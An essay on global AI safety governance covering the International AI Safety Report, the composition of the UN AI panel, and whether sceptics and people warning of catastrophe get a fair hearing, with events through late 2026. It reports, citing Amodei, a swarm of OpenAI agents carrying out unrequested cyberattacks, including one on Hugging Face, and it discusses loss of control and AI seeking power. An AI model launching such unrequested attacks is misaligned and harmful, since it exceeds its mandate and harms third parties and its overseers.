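In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments called for a shared scientific review of advanced AI. This led to the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the British government commissioned the 2026 edition and that its AI Security Institute provided a secretariat.

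People from the Global South contributed to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mostly as reviewers. The report lists 33 writers besides the chair, nearly all at European or North American institutions. One exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. The 24 senior advisers include two at Tsinghua University in China, one in Brazil and one in Chile. The advisory panel is broader, with nominees from 29 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and Mexico, but not the United States. However, the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had the final say over the text. African organisations such as the African Centre for Technology Studies also commented on drafts.

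According to the UK government's notice of members for the *International AI Safety Report*, seats on the report's advisory panel go to the countries that Britain invited to Bletchley Park in 2023, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those invitations therefore still largely determine which governments can nominate someone to the panel.

The 2026 edition also covers less. The first edition discussed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but Bengio and colleagues limited the second to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They said careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the UN panel would deal with broader concerns. This division of labour is sensible if governments give the UN panel as much attention as the Safety Report. If they don't, the more influential document now omits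 several of the harms that critics in the Global South care about most.

The agenda of the summits became broader. After Bletchley Park, governments met in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025, and in New Delhi in February 2026 for the India AI Impact Summit, which no longer had "safety" in its name. This was partly a change of emphasis, since the Bletchley Declaration had already recognised human rights, fairness and privacy while stressing the dangers of frontier AI.

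India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 report that safety remained a critical priority. For the Global South, he added, safety was closely tied to inclusion and strong institutions, and fair access to data and computing power was also essential. His British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, said he looked forward to a summit about inclusive growth and a sustainable future. Ministers usually praise each other's summits, but in an outside analysis, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, BISI also welcomed the New Delhi summit as the first opportunity for the Global South to lead on AI governance.

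People who consider extinction the most urgent problem have reason to regret the change, because a day spent on access to computing power leaves less time to discuss loss of control. The new name did not satisfy every critic either, since Orembo made her complaint about the international agenda months after the New Delhi summit.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) in August 2025. The UN wanted to include countries that others had left out. Its trade and development body counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call. The secretary-general chose 40 of them for their expertise, while also considering geography, sex and discipline, and allowed no more than two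 from any country. There are 21 men and 19 women, with the following nationalities:

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia | 12 |
| Asia and the Middle East, including Türkiye | 12 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Canada and the United States | 3 |
| Australia | 1 |

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair say in shaping AI governance. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

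Governments had also disagreed about what fair representation required. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some link to the panel's administration. Northern governments strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Experts chosen by ministers may tell them what they want to hear, but if governments have no role, countries with few well-known scientists have to rely on others to notice those scientists.

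Nationality is also an imperfect guide to whose perspective a member brings. Oweke notes that four members work mainly for large American technology companies. Only two of the 40 members are American, so at least two of those four must be nationals of other countries. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Like other conflicts of interest, such ties are a reason to check the panel's work more closely. Members must disclose their interests to the UN.

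Some people work on both the panel and the Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are also members of the panel. Because of this overlap, any agreement between the panel and the report is not fully independent evidence.

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel discussed mistranslation, sexual deepfakes, children's mental health and the concentration of wealth. It also warned that AI capabilities were outpacing efforts to manage the risks, which could lead to catastrophe, and that nobody had reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Twelve of the panel's members come from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, so the report is some evidence that concern about catastrophe does not depend on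 a Western membership. The evidence is modest because Bengio has himself been prominent in warning of catastrophe and no member had to endorse every point.

Changing the membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would not close some of the gaps in its work. The General Assembly restricted it to non-military matters, so it cannot assess the autonomous weapons that worried Abungu and his co-authors. Its task is to synthesise existing research, and it acknowledges that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Economic studies concentrate on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. A Ugandan member may know that most of her neighbours work informally, but she can't cite research on how AI affects them if none has been done.

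### From missing people to prejudice or error

The figures for Africa and South America are good evidence of unequal opportunity. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so most researchers elsewhere had little chance to work on a leading system. The large response to the UN's open call also makes it hard to argue that people outside the usual countries aren't interested.

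To infer prejudice from an unbalanced membership, one also needs to know what share of the qualified candidates belonged to the underrepresented group. If a body picks 33 writers at random from a pool in which 2% of candidates work in Africa, it will pick no one who works there about half the time (0.98³³ ≈ 0.51), so their absence would be unremarkable. If 20% of the pool worked in Africa, that would happen only about once in 1,600 attempts (0.8³³ ≈ 0.0006), and their absence would be highly suspicious.

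If the organisers count only authors at leading AI conferences as qualified, the African pool is tiny. That restriction is easy to defend for a chapter on how models behave during training, but it makes much less sense for a chapter on fraud, where someone who has investigated mobile-money scams in Nairobi may know more than any conference author. Organisers who keep the restriction for the fraud chapter without a reason may be acting on the stereotype Png described.

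Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, adds that academic gatekeepers can hold back unfamiliar perspectives through their control of journals and accepted methods. Prejudice could then shrink the pool of candidates before anyone chose a panel, and even a fair choice among those left would preserve the unfairness. Drawing on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, Mollema also describes how academics expect scholars from the Global South to readily supply knowledge about their own cultures. A panel that consulted its African members only about Africa would look balanced but waste their knowledge of AI.

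Leaving people out makes an assessment wrong only if they have evidence that the others lack, as they sometimes do. The UN panel reports that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, so a team that tested a model only in English could underestimate how easily someone might misuse it. Results from one country may also not hold in another. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish studies have found almost no effect on jobs or wages. Since results differ this much between two rich countries, neither country's results are a safe guide to AI's effects in Kenya.

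Much of the missing evidence about the danger of losing control of AI is inside the companies. The panel says that government experts mainly receive whatever test results developers choose to share, and that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. Mollema uses the term "epistemic domination" for one party's power to control what evidence another can see. Officials in Ottawa and Nairobi are both subject to that power, and adding members from Africa and Latin America to a panel would not give it access to the companies' unpublished tests.

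## Is the testimony of sceptics dismissed unfairly?

Some of the people who feel shut out of the debate over catastrophe work inside the institutions that shape it. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a paper criticising their own field, the study of how humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects. They said they had lost friends and collaborators by writing it. Their account is a good test of the charge that sceptics are dismissed unfairly, because people in the movement they criticised replied publicly.

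### The argument of "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, did not deny that humanity could go extinct, and they called the study of global catastrophes vital. They count as sceptics because they thought the field ranked AI so high among the dangers on the strength of speculation. They also thought that a narrow set of values lay behind the field's priorities. They called this set the "techno-utopian approach" and divided it into three beliefs:

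- Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring forms of life beyond present human biology, such as digital minds or people who live far longer.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, no matter who enjoys it or when they live.
- Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

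Together these beliefs make extinction look far worse than any other disaster. Cremer and Kemp quote an estimate of 10¹⁶ future people (ten thousand trillion), even if humanity never leaves Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save ten million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷). Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today would get eight lives. So two people who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of more than a million on the value of reducing it.

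Cremer and Kemp argued that most people do not hold utilitarian or transhumanist beliefs. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Neither survey sampled the general public. Cremer and Kemp accepted that nobody knew how many people would agree with transhumanism, and that a rare belief can be true.

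They objected that people with unusual values were advising governments about risks that everyone would bear. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and technology billionaires provided much of the money. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. It had also given more than $14 million to Cremer's own institute.

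In a later version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that scholars often rank AI above climate change partly because they have so little data about AI. Climate science rules out some accounts of how warming might kill everyone, whereas nobody can yet rule out a speculative account of how AI might. They also worried about some of the proposed remedies. An authoritarian state could misuse ubiquitous surveillance, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed as a protection against dangerous technologies. Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, had named AI as the biggest risk of the next hundred years but recommended research on safe general AI instead of delay. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from its ethics, to borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, and to let citizens deliberate about which risks to take.

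Cremer and Kemp were right that priorities depend on values. But people can object to the death of eight billion people without being transhumanists, and Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories give reasons to prevent it. Their argument therefore weakens the claim that preventing extinction must come before everything else, but it has little bearing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Their complaint about delay is also out of date. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that the chief executive of Anthropic called in September 2026 for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the development of AI.

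### How the field responded

Cremer described the paper's reception in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the research on existential risk. The paper had gone through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, around half of whom the authors had picked because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers engaged carefully and improved the paper. Others accused the authors of bad intentions or a lack of rigour, and some tried to stop publication. Cremer said that these were often senior scholars who feared that criticising the movement's central figures would make it impossible to get money from its donors, though she did not know whether this fear was justified.

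Several funders replied. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the effective altruism movement, said he was sorry about what the authors had gone through and offered to fund in-depth criticism. Another grant-maker wrote that the paper would not count as "a black mark" against the authors or their institutions. The head of EA Funds, a grant-making body for the movement, was also interested in paying for critiques.

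One commenter thought the hostility had a simpler cause, that the paper was poorly argued. The commenter said it attempted too much, asserted claims without defending them, ignored answers its opponents had already given, and never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. The commenter agreed that a field is in terrible shape if people lose funding for criticising its dominant view, but thought it fair for them to lose funding for criticising it badly. The commenter thought funders even had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm.

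Others found this alarming. One wrote that funding should never depend on agreement with the funder. Someone answered that an animal rights charity can surely prefer applicants who care about animals. The reply was that a funder that keeps evaluating the same researchers may start by checking that they care about animals and end by rewarding them for reaching its own conclusions.

The main difficulty in judging the case is that a reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion will often sincerely believe that the paper is badly argued. Cremer said that reviewers demanded far more proof from her and Kemp than the field had ever demanded for "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The field had adopted that idea, she said, with almost no peer-reviewed support. If so, the reviewers held critics to a standard that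 they did not apply to allies. But Cremer was judging her own case, and an outsider would need to see how reviewers had treated papers of similar quality on both sides.

Any injustice here would be incidental, like that of Fricker's referees who dogmatically dislike a research method. Nothing in Cremer's post suggests that reviewers looked down on the authors because of their sex, race or nationality. A prominent opponent of longtermism had been involved in an early draft, which could have affected some people's reactions, but Cremer later said that the people she was complaining about had not known this.

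The funders' promises are some evidence that they did not intend to retaliate, but the promises came too late for anyone who had already decided to keep quiet. Cremer said that many people in the movement had privately thanked her and Kemp but would not have dared to write such a paper themselves. If those people were wrong to expect punishment, no hearer had treated them unjustly, but the field still lost their criticisms. Grant records could show whether people did worse than comparable applicants after criticising the movement. Cremer and Kemp's paper did reach readers, as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in September 2024.

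### The label of denial

Yampolskiy is much more open about whom he thinks people should discount. In *AI Risk Skepticism* he defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or "unwarranted doubt" that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He compares it to denial of human-caused climate change, and the AI industry to the tobacco companies that insisted cigarettes were safe. He also repeats a suggestion by the researcher Seth Baum to "create reputation costs" for misinformation about superintelligence.

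His position is more careful than the label suggests. He calls denying the risks of existing AI systems "pure denialism", but accepts the word "skepticism" for doubts about the risks of future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test those systems yet. By that definition, many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction are not deniers. He also praises the sceptics who corrected early researchers' overconfidence about AI, and discloses that he would benefit if the field of AI safety grew. He lists about 35 objections and answers most of them, some in only a sentence or two.

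A sceptic can still object that Yampolskiy uses consensus against dissenters but sets it aside when the majority disagrees with him. His definition relies on a scientific consensus, but he also says that most mainstream AI researchers have been sceptical, and that it would not matter if they all were, because facts are not subject to a vote.

He also treats expertise unevenly. He points out that people happily ignore business executives' opinions on cancer, and he wants them to give amateurs' opinions on AI safety much less weight. But the "good practices" he passes on for persuading general audiences include citing Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and Bill Gates, a business executive, as credible people who have spoken about AI risk. Citing them may well persuade an audience, but he is not holding allies to the same standard.

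The most serious problem is his claim that "a sharp mind" can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. A hearer who believed this would take doubt as a sign that the sceptic had not read enough or was not very bright. More reading would not help the sceptic, because the hearer would accept only agreement as proof of having understood the literature.

In 2023 Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean published a longer survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*. It separates denialists, who dismiss the idea of danger, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. They describe sceptics as measured and well informed, but then classify sceptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", so a reader learns that an argument is a mistake before learning what it is. The Alignment Forum, a website where many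 researchers who worry about AI discuss their work, has a more neutral entry on *AI Risk Skepticism*, which defines it as the view that people overstate or misunderstand the risks.

The label "denier" targets an opinion, so identity prejudice probably has little to do with it. It could still cause incidental testimonial injustice if it leads readers to stop listening to particular sceptics. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same sceptical argument, telling only one group that the author is a "denier", and comparing how much each group believes the argument.

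### Are sceptics heard?

Warners' contempt does not seem to have kept sceptics out of public life. Sceptical views were easy to find in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic were warning of extinction. President Trump called concern about AI risks a "hoax" and said that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). Vice President JD Vance told Americans that they "should not be scared". He also called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*.

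Two weeks later Vance dismissed the fear that AI could seize nuclear weapons like Skynet, the machine in the *Terminator* films. But he also warned that the most powerful models already posed significant cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). Franzen writes that the Speaker of the House and the Department of War also dismissed fears of losing control of AI. In his own essay for the technology publication VentureBeat, he too told readers that they shouldn't worry about extinction.

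The public seemed to be moving away from the sceptics' view. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI. But sceptics have still had a hearing, even if they fail to persuade most of the public.

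People who expect slower progress than the AI companies do also have a regular platform. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

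In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their field at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A person who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of such AI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

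Experts can expect advanced AI to take a long time and still think it could cause a catastrophe. The same experts gave an 11% chance, on average, that by 2040 AI would prove as momentous as the rise of humans. Most of them (57.5%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public, but someone who expects that could still see a 5% chance of extinction. So the panel shows that moderate views about the speed of progress are heard, but it is weaker evidence on whether doubts about extinction are.

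The Forecasting Research Institute has also listened to critics. It corrected both its report and its forum post after readers of the Effective Altruism Forum objected to how it had framed and reported one of its questions, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### What a poor forecasting record shows

Some hearers discount sceptics because AI has repeatedly progressed faster than cautious forecasters expected. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and released it.

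The experts' forecast was probably too slow, though they did give better than even odds to something that happened. An expert who spread the 60% evenly over the fifteen years from 2026 to 2040 would have given 2026 a 4% chance. A colleague who had given 2026 a 20% chance now has a better claim to be believed about the pace of progress. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the colleague's view over the expert's by five (0.20 ÷ 0.04).

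AI also nearly reached one of the 2026 survey's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. The research group METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

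Forecasters who expect very fast progress have also had to revise their dates. The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), three of the group's researchers moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later during 2025, and two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its forecasts slightly. In November it shortened them sharply, and everyone who wrote that update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

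A hearer who holds mistimed forecasts against sceptics should therefore hold them against warners too, and should give both sides credit for changing their minds. Many members of the panel changed theirs. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's expected importance from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

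How much these errors matter for catastrophe depends on why a sceptic doubts it. A simple way to separate the reasons is:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose two sceptics both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%. The first thinks very powerful AI has a 5% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The second puts those chances at 50% and 2%. If recent progress convinces both that very powerful AI is 90% likely to arrive, the first should now put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, and the second at 1.8%.

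Surveys of scepticism include arguments that powerful AI is far off and arguments that it would not be dangerous. Some sceptics have said that superintelligence is centuries away, or that worrying about it is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Progress in 2026 badly damaged those arguments. *AI Risk Skepticism* also quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argued that humans evolved a desire to control resources and other people, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Franzen assumes that AI could become immensely powerful, and argues that it would then be intelligent enough to value humanity. Yampolskiy answers that high intelligence does not imply benevolence and that AI systems may seek control for economic and strategic reasons. Evidence of greater capability, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, does little to settle this disagreement.

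People who were repeatedly and confidently wrong about AI may understand it less well than they think, so it is reasonable to trust their views about how it will behave somewhat less. But those views should be discounted less than their predicted dates, and only for the people who made the mistakes. Other sceptics' predictions of slow progress, for example, are not a good reason to dismiss Franzen.

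### Sceptics with and without power

Trump and Vance can influence policy even if nobody trusts their judgement of AI. People may discount their views for partisan reasons, which can be unfair. Franzen seems to have been aware of this, since before agreeing with Trump about extinction, he told his readers that he always votes for Democrats. But it is hard to see this as a systematic injustice against two of the most powerful people in the world. They may receive too much credibility if audiences assume that people in high office know how AI systems behave.

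Cremer and Kemp had much less protection. They worked in a small field where a few donors with similar views paid for much of the research, so a reputation for disloyalty could have hurt one job application after another. Fricker's point that incidental injustice can ruin a life applies to people in this position. Their case is the most plausible of those considered here, although Cremer's account alone is not enough to show that prejudice caused the hostility.

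Besides this hostility, a sceptic in Nairobi or Lagos could face prejudice against Africans as judges of technology, and that prejudice could make the injustice systematic.

Content-focused injustice depends on what the sceptic says. Dembroff and Whitcomb's conditions do not cover the claim that superintelligence is impossible, because that claim is not about an oppressed group. They could cover the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the treatment of Kenyan data workers, if a funder rejected it out of contempt for those workers. A funder who rejected it after reading Hoes and Gilardi's experiments might be giving the experiments too much weight, but he would have a reason the sceptic could examine and answer.

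## Are those who warn of catastrophe dismissed unfairly?

People who warn of catastrophe complain that others explain their views away instead of examining their reasons. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) told readers of the business magazine Fortune that extinction was not coming and that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." In 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who thought that claims about AI and extinction sounded more like religion than research. Vance treated the fear as science fiction in his remark about Skynet. Those who warn of catastrophe sometimes do this to one another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained in an earlier essay about people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way.

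Some of these labels may be accurate, since some warnings probably are marketing. But a fervent or self-interested person can still have a good argument, and a listener who starts with the label may never consider the argument.

### Big bang, low bar

Even people who think the warners are probably wrong may owe them a hearing, as the philosopher Huw Price argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He starts from a safety rule: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A simple formula shows why:

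smallest probability worth acting on = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

Suppose an inquiry into a warning costs $10 million and would prevent the predicted loss if the warning is true. For a loss of $20 million, the inquiry is worth its cost only if the warning has at least a 50% chance of being true. For a loss of $10 billion, a 0.1% chance is enough, and for a loss of $10 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance is enough.

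Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price then argues that the side whose mistake would do more damage has to prove more. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. A mistake about AI could kill eight billion people, so Price concludes that people who want to set the risk aside, even experts, need a far stronger case than people who want to examine it.

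New risks have no accident record, so he also recommends listening to whoever is most likely to understand the technology. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on its booster rockets, warned managers of a possible catastrophe six months before the January 1986 launch. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against it. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

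Price mainly criticized a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk fearmongering. He argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger with the certainty that such a danger requires.

His argument strongly supports examining warnings, but it gives less support to expensive remedies. A precaution that costs $1 trillion and would prevent a $10 trillion loss is worth taking only if the warning is at least 10% likely to be true. Slowing AI down could also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. That comparison is shaky because airlines make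 millions of separate flights, while humanity may build superintelligent AI only once.

Another danger is that anyone could demand a hearing by imagining a bigger disaster. Price's advice to listen to experts helps, since leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley take the risk seriously. But hearers then have to judge who counts as an expert, and reputation can mislead them.

### The reputation trap

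A subject can become so disreputable that scientists avoid it whatever the evidence. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls this a reputation trap. People ridicule the subject and anyone who takes it seriously. Other scientists avoid the evidence for fear of losing their own reputations, and they ignore evidence from those who take the subject seriously because those people are already disreputable.

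His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can occur near room temperature. In 2011 he and a physicist friend bet a dinner on two improbable reports. A respected team seemed to have found neutrinos travelling faster than light, and an Italian engineer with a chequered past said he had built a cold fusion reactor. The friend agreed that the neutrinos were harder to reconcile with known physics, but bet on them because of who had reported them. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly fastened optical lead.

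That did not mean the reactor worked, and most physicists still rejected cold fusion when Price wrote. He accepts that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. Scientists can usually take their time to find the exceptions, but if one of them is a warning of catastrophe, the delay could do great harm.

Price had seen the same problem with extreme risks. When he and the astronomer Martin Rees were planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, he described some of its subjects as "a bit flakey". They hoped Cambridge's prestige would make these subjects more respectable. As a founder of the centre, Price has a stake in warnings about these risks getting a hearing.

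### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

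Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, also agreed. Marks said that the more senior the employees, the more concerned they were.

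Four days after Coxon's announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

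Those who warned of catastrophe had powerful support. Samrat X and Sharma report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that AI company staff, American lawmakers and the European Union had all called for limits that week, while Trump said he had no concerns about extinction.

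Trump went on to blame "negative" forces, according to *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces* (The New Indian Express, 2026). He also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, Edelson reported in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026). Trump opposed new rules on the grounds that the government already had enough power over AI companies and that restrictions would help China, but neither is a reason to think that AI is safe.

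Some writers also focused on the motives behind the warnings. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argued that stories of rogue AI impress investors. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story imposed by the industry. But the day before the site published Marx's essay, it had run one in which the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that the threat was real. Franzen, who is not worried about extinction, addressed the danger itself, arguing, for example, that people could use other powerful AI systems to fight a hostile one.

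People do seem to have listened to those who warn of catastrophe. Franzen quotes the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, who described the polling as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. Those who give the warnings have a better complaint against critics who heard them but responded only to their motives.

### Does commercial interest explain the warnings?

Serazio argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Karpf makes a more careful version of the argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. He writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

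Karpf is especially doubtful about the outside evaluators. He argues that they would depend on the company they were checking if Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its own staff, and would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth as much. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with its client Enron, and wants governments to enforce the rules. These are good reasons not to let Amodei design his own oversight. But they concern Amodei's proposed remedies, and someone who accepted them all could still think Hubinger's estimate was about right.

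It is also unclear whether companies generally gain from frightening people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down. It also cites whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which a company that wanted more alarm would have little reason to do. However, the support for Amodei in 2026 shows that AI executives do not always play risks down. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so this paper also deserves a careful check.

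The theory that warnings of catastrophe are marketing fits Coxon worst. In 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report, he says Anthropic's leaders are largely to blame for starting the latest race to build self-improving AI. He also says they distrusted China and the American government so much that they did not believe negotiation was possible. A company is unlikely to promote itself with such accusations. People who resign may want attention or have a grudge, but a critic who alleges either motive needs evidence about the particular person.

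Still, a resignation is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. If one AI researcher in a thousand would resign in alarm even when the danger was slight, there would still be five such resignations among 5,000 researchers. The number of worried people is more informative. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, though people could sign it without expecting extinction. Marks's remark about senior staff would be useful evidence if a survey confirmed it, particularly since senior staff probably have the most to lose from a slowdown.

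Anthropic's later conduct is mixed evidence on whether the warnings were only advertising. The company went public in November 2026, as Karpf had expected. In the same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them. If Anthropic gave something up to take those steps, they count against the idea that the warnings were only advertising. But a reputation for caution may also attract customers.

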